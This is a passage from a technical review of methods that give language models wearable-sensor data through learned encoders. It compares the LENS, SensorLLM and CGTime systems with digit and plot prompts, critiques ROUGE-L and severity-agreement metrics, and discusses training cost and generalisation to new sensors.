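The vectors go into the prompt among the ordinary words. Measuring heart rate every ten seconds for four hours gives 1,440 readings, which are encoded as 180 vectors. All seven channels together take 336 vectors. With the accompanying text, a prompt averaged about 930 tokens. The same data took about 3,700 tokens as plots and 15,800 as digits.

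A vector of 5,120 numbers can easily hold eight readings, so encoding them doesn't have to lose information. But training determines what information the language model can use. If no training example includes a question about a faint tremor, the encoder may not learn to represent one clearly.

The dataset contains 50,957 questionnaires from 258 people with major depression, who reported their symptoms three times a day. Xu and colleagues trained their system on data from 180 people and kept 40 others for the final test. A program converted the answers into sentences, and a language model reworded them. The target text therefore describes how people said they felt, and some of it, such as appetite, is hard to infer from heart rate or steps by any method.

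To isolate the effect of the encoder, they fine-tuned the same 14-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5, on the same data written as digits:

| Measure (0 to 1) | Digits | Encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Single questions: word overlap (ROUGE-L) | 0.172 | 0.603 |
| Single questions: agreement on severity | not reported | 0.732 |
| Summaries: word overlap (ROUGE-L) | 0.390 | 0.410 |
| Summaries: agreement on symptoms and severity | 0.583 | 0.601 |

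The encoder appears to do much better in the first row, but there is hardly any difference in the last row. The paper also measures how well the summaries cover the right symptoms. The model that read digits scored 0.789, and the paper gives two figures for the encoder, 0.753 and 0.801, so it isn't clear which model did better.

### Why word overlap is weak evidence

ROUGE-L compares an answer with a reference text by finding the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. If that sequence has L words, then

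```
precision = L / words in the answer
recall    = L / words in the reference
ROUGE-L   = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)
```

If the reference is "The user often felt tired in the past four hours", the answer "The user never felt tired in the past four hours" scores 0.9 because it shares nine of the ten words, although it means the opposite. "Fatigue was frequent this afternoon" is correct but scores zero because it shares none of the reference's words.

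The same problem appears in *LENS*. On single questions, an untrained model that saw plots had a ROUGE-L of 0.136, compared with 0.603 for the trained encoder, but its agreement on severity was 0.687, close to the encoder's 0.732. Most of the difference in word overlap is probably because the trained encoder had learned the wording of the reference answers. The low score of the model fine-tuned on digits is harder to explain, because it had trained on the same wording. Without its severity score, there is no way to tell whether it misread the data or just phrased its answers differently.

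Agreement on severity is a better measure, but it is generous. An exact match on the four-level scale earns 1, a miss by one level 0.75 and a miss by two levels 0.25. In the study, people described their fatigue as "not at all" 11% of the time, "sometimes" 17%, "often" 36% and "constantly" 36%. A program that always answered "often" would score

```
0.355 + 0.75 × (0.174 + 0.359) + 0.25 × 0.112 = 0.78
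```

Choosing the best fixed answer for each of the nine depression questions in the same way gives an average of about 0.75. The encoder's 0.732 also covers a few other questions and comes from a smaller group of test participants, so the two figures aren't exactly comparable. Still, the encoder's score is no evidence that the model used the sensor data.

Xu and colleagues also tested the summaries by giving the model sensor data from other participants while keeping the reference texts the same. ROUGE-L barely changed, from 0.410 to 0.408, but agreement on symptoms and severity fell from 0.601 to 0.480. The readings therefore do affect the summaries, although about four fifths of the agreement score remained with another person's data.

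Thirteen mental health professionals rated the accuracy of the summaries from 1 to 5, where 3 meant that six or seven of twelve symptoms had the right severity. The encoder averaged 2.61. A larger model without special training, given plots and a few examples, averaged 2.69, which was not significantly different. A model without special training that was given digits averaged 1.53, but its prompt incorrectly described the heart rate data as one reading per minute instead of six.

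### Descriptions that a program computes

Training text is more useful if it describes the readings themselves. *SensorLLM* (Li, Deldari and colleagues, 2024) uses a program to find the rising, falling and steady stretches in motion data and fill in sentence templates with the trends and times. It then uses these descriptions to train a small network that connects an existing time-series encoder, Chronos, to Llama 3, without changing either model.

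Five experts rated the resulting descriptions of short recordings between 3.1 and 4.7 out of 5, depending on the dataset. GPT-4o's descriptions, written from digits, got 1.7 to 2.4. GPT-4o had no training on the templates, so its lower scores may again be partly due to style.

Activity recognition is a fairer test because it has definite answers. Li and colleagues added a final layer that chooses one activity from a fixed list and trained it on labelled recordings. The result beat 11 other trained methods on four of five datasets. These are the F1 scores, in percent:

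| Dataset | Best other method | *SensorLLM* | Without training on descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| USC-HAD | 60.2 | 61.2 | 45.0 |
| UCI-HAR | 93.2 | 91.2 | 82.0 |
| PAMAP2 | 84.6 | 86.2 | 75.4 |
| MHealth | 83.4 | 89.4 | 77.4 |
| CAPTURE-24 | 43.6 | 48.6 | 46.0 |

*SensorLLM*'s scores on USC-HAD varied by several points between training runs, so its one-point lead there means little. The last column shows that training on descriptions of simple trends improved recognition on every dataset, by 9 to 16 points on four of them. Apparently, a language model can't make full use of a good encoder's vectors until it has learned what they represent.

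The system rescales each segment before encoding it, which removes the constant offset from gravity and makes noise from a still wrist look as large as the signal from walking. To restore this information, the prompt still gives each channel's mean and variance as text. Removing that text lowered the score on USC-HAD from 61.2 to 49.6.

In *Decoupling Perception from Description*, Feng, Xie and colleagues (August 2026) extended computed descriptions to many more properties. They point out that when a language model reads a series and writes the training description, the next model learns its mistakes. For example, in *Thoth*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary text models without an encoder on descriptions that GPT-5.2 had written from digits and plots. Their models improved considerably, but any errors by GPT-5.2 would have gone into the training data.

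Feng and colleagues instead had code calculate up to 169 statistics for each series and used a language model only to put them into words. They described how each channel relates to a few combined signals rather than to every other channel. If three combined signals capture most of the variation in 20 channels, this takes 60 relations instead of 190. They used the descriptions to train CGTime, a 4-billion-parameter language model with an encoder, and then rewarded it for stating numbers close to the calculated ones.

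CGTime scored 0.283 on a scale from 0 to 1 when asked for one statistic of a series with several channels. GPT-5.4-nano, reading digits without code, scored 0.203, and GPT-4o-mini scored 0.173. The overall results imply that CGTime and GPT-5.4-nano nearly tied on single-channel series, at about 0.29 each. The comparison included no frontier model.

Even with several channels, only 32% of CGTime's answers were within 25% of the true value. The code that produced the reference answers gets all of them right by definition, so an encoder is a poor substitute for code on questions that ask for a statistic. Other encoder models did worse. ChatTS, with 14 billion parameters, scored 0.134, below GPT-4o-mini. In *HEARTS*, a time-series language model also did poorly compared with the models that used code.

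### Training data and new sensors

Encoders need recordings paired with text or labels, which can be expensive to collect. The *LENS* study paid participants $1 per questionnaire, or roughly $51,000 for the questionnaires in the dataset, whereas rewording the answers would have cost less than $8 at commercial prices. When the encoder model was trained on a tenth of the data, agreement on the summaries fell from 0.601 to 0.545, below the 0.583 of the model that read digits and was trained on all the data. An encoder also requires access to the language model's internals, so a developer who can only send text and images to a commercial service can't add one.

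There is little evidence that an encoder works with sensors it wasn't trained on. *SensorLLM* scored 91.0 on UCI-HAR when it learned descriptions from a different dataset, compared with 91.2 when it learned both descriptions and activities from UCI-HAR. But the two datasets had the same channels, and the final layer was still trained on labelled UCI-HAR recordings. The system also marks each channel with its own learned tokens, so a new type of sensor would need new tokens and more training. *LENS* was tested on new participants, but they wore the same watch as the participants in the training data.

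Words make it easier to add a new measurement, because a prompt can name it. *TimeSRL* predicted anxiety in one dataset with an average error of 1.29 after training only on another dataset, which came from different devices, compared with 1.24 after training on the same dataset. For depression, training on the other dataset raised the error more, from 1.22 to 1.43.

Encoders don't prevent invented descriptions either. When CGTime described a series in its own words, its numerical claims scored 0.399 for accuracy on average. That was the best result in the test, but many of the numbers were still wrong. A user can't check them against the prompt, because the prompt contains vectors instead of readings. A program with access to the original recording can check them, as one did during CGTime's training.
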